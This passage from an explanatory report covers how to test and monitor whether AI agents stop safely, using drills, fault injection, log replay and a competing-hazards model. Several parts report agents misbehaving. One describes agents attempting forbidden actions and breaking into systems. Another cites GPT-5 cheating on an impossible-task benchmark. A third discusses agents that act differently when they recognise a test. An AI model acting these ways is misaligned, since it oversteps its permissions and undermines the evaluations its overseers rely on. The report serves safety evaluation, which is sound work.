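An agent can meet its overall target and still miss every one of the most dangerous cases. Suppose one demand in 200 is a request to delete the live database, and the agent handles every demand correctly except these, where it always fails to stop. Its miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, yet the company can expect to lose its database about once a year. A random set of 299 trials has a 22 percent chance of containing no such request.

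The company therefore has to test severe cases separately and set a lower limit for each. The number of tests needed grows quickly. For the Sizewell B target at 99 percent confidence, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* gives a requirement of between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. Blocking an irreversible deletion at a gate and checking every path to it is usually easier than showing through trials that a language model will almost never attempt it.

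#### New models and old evidence

How much a company can reuse its old logs after changing its agent depends on the change. Zhao and colleagues examine this by replaying logged jobs under a proposed new rule. If the change is a stricter gate that ends the job, each replay follows the log until the gate would first have fired. The replay keeps any harm the agent did before that point and drops everything after it, since the job would have ended there.

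This works only if the log shows when each harm occurred. In one set of 300 jobs, the researchers used these times to certify that at most 6.4 percent of jobs would do harm under the new gate. Without the times, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9 percent, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop.

A gate that refuses a step and lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because the old log doesn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the sandbox before risky steps and reran only the jobs that the new gate would have interrupted. They reached the same decisions as live tests for two such gates, approving one and rejecting the other. Given the existing log, the reruns needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test designed to reach both decisions.

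Almost none of the earlier test results can be reused for a new model. When the researchers reran 99 logged jobs on the same inputs, the unchanged model reproduced all of them, but a new model reproduced none. If the invented company updates its model every month and repeats the 299 trials each time, it needs 3,588 trials a year.

#### Agents that behave differently under test

An agent may stop more readily when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate how likely each session was to be an evaluation. Sessions from the two standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98 once they included the shutdown request. Sessions built from real developers' conversations scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use. Building tests from recorded conversations may therefore make them more realistic, although the scores don't show whether the tested models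 recognised them as tests.

Telling an agent about a control can also change what it does. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up on 181 of 400 jobs, more than expected from the logs of unannounced runs. If a company announces the gate in its tests but not in live use, or the reverse, its tests may not show how the agent will behave in live use.

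### Drills, injected faults and live monitoring

With 200 demands a year, real work would take about eighteen months to supply 299 trials, so the company has to create most of them. One method is *fault injection*, where engineers cause a fault on purpose, for example by cutting off the log store or feeding the agent contradictory readings, so they know that a stop is needed and when. But the mix of injected faults has to match the mix in real work. Suppose the agent misses 0.5 percent of stops when evidence is missing and 6 percent when readings conflict, and conflicts make up a fifth of real demands. Its true miss rate is 1.6 percent. If only one injected fault in twenty is a conflict, the measured rate will be about 0.8 percent, which appears to meet the target.

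A drill tests whether every part of a stop works, including the parts outside the agent. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes one for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, then withdraws its permission halfway through, while a message to a supplier and an account update are still queued. Rather than accept a green light on the control panel as evidence, testers check independently that the queued actions stopped, that the agent's credentials no longer work, that any tasks it passed on have ended, and that the logs recorded all this.

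Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that organisations should run such drills on agents working together, since testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do. The break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 agents that were supposed to be working separately.

How often to hold a drill depends on how often the stop breaks without anyone noticing. *Politiques de Tests Partiels & Systèmes de Sécurité* (2010) distinguishes partial tests, which detect only certain failures, from full tests, which detect them all, and averages the probability of failure over the time between full tests. Suppose changes to permissions or software break the company's stop once every two years on average, and it stays broken until the next full drill. With monthly drills, the stop is broken about 2 percent of the time, twice the permitted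 miss rate. Weekly drills reduce this to about 0.5 percent. A partial test, such as checking that the stop button sends a signal, would not show that the signal still reaches the agent.

US government guidance recommends testing the monitors as well as the stop. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls and monitors. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are bait that reveals when an agent has reached somewhere it shouldn't.

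Monitoring in service can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks. Internal use of the model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole runs, then restored limited access.

However, reviewing live jobs at random is a poor way to find missed stops. In the invented company, with a 2 percent false-stop rate, the agent carries on in 9,606 jobs a year, and only two of these are missed stops. A random sample of 500 of these jobs has about a one in ten chance of including at least one missed stop. Reviewers will find more by choosing jobs that came close to a limit or needed repair afterwards. False stops are easier to find because the agent stops only 394 times a year, so engineers can review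 every stop.

#### Starting with a smaller claim

A company can start by justifying a short period of limited use, rather than a full year of unrestricted use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. Test flights of a new type can support confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, though they can't show that the type will be safe over hundreds of millions of flights. If the first six months pass without a failure, they become evidence for a larger fleet over the next six.

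The repair agent could begin with a tenth of the jobs, where it would face about 20 demands a year. It could miss up to 10 percent of them and stay within 0.2 harms a year, and 29 trials without a miss would support that bound at 95 percent confidence. (Collins also gives 29, but swaps the 90 percent reliability and the 95 percent confidence.) Each reviewed demand in live use adds to the evidence for taking on more jobs, as long as the model and its permissions stay the same. At 20 demands a year this evidence builds slowly, so the company would still need drills to increase the agent's share of jobs quickly.

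### Measuring stops and violations together

The target of 1 percent assumes that one missed stop in ten does harm. If three in ten do, the permitted miss rate falls to a third of a percent, and the number of trials required without a miss rises from 299 to 898. To measure the harmful fraction, testers have to record what the agent does after it fails to stop, including any action outside its permissions.

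Bouke gives a more general reason to measure both in the same study. The argument uses a model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen. An agent attempts a task repeatedly, and any attempt can end the run if the agent completes the task, stops safely or oversteps its permissions. Otherwise it tries again until its budget runs out. Bouke calls the three endings *competing hazards* because each prevents the others, so an agent that stops early has fewer chances to overstep.

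The earlier formula for an agent that can't complete its task within its permissions, $ab/(ab+g)$, is the case of this model with no limit on attempts. With a limit of $K$ attempts, the chance that the agent oversteps becomes

$$F(K) = \frac{ab}{ab+g}\left[1-(1-ab-g)^K\right]$$

As before, $a$ is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden at each attempt (2 percent), $b$ the chance that the environment allows it (50 percent), and $g$ the chance of a safe stop (4 percent). A limit of five attempts lowers the chance of overstepping from 20 percent to 4.5 percent, and a sixth attempt would raise it above 5 percent. If ten agents each have a limit of five attempts and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one oversteps is 37 percent. Agents that share what they find could do better or worse, and Bouke proposes to test this.

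A study that records only one kind of ending can't separate these probabilities. Suppose two agents each stop safely in 80 of 100 runs on impossible tasks. In the other 20, one agent repeats harmless commands until its budget runs out, while the other breaks into another system. A test that counts only safe stops gives both the same score. Counting only violations would give a perfect score to an agent that ran out of budget just before it would have overstepped. Bouke therefore treats a run that uses up its budget as unfinished, not as a success or a failure.

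Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a test with contradictory tasks, in which GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could flag a task for a person. The test did not record flags as outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from stopping and how much from fewer attempts to cheat. In another study, agents attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. Counting only the successes would have made the agents seem much safer than they would be with looser permissions.

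Attempts to stop can fail too. In one incident Bouke reviewed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. A record of only how the run ended would show the agent carrying on, even though a fault in the surrounding system had kept it from stopping.

None of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined releases all the data needed to estimate Bouke's model, which isn't surprising because they were designed for other purposes. A company testing its own agent can collect the data from the start. For each attempt, it would record whether the agent tried to stop, whether the stop took effect, whether the agent tried something forbidden and whether the environment allowed it. It would also record the limit on attempts and whether the agent knew about it, because an agent that knows it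 has one attempt left may behave differently.
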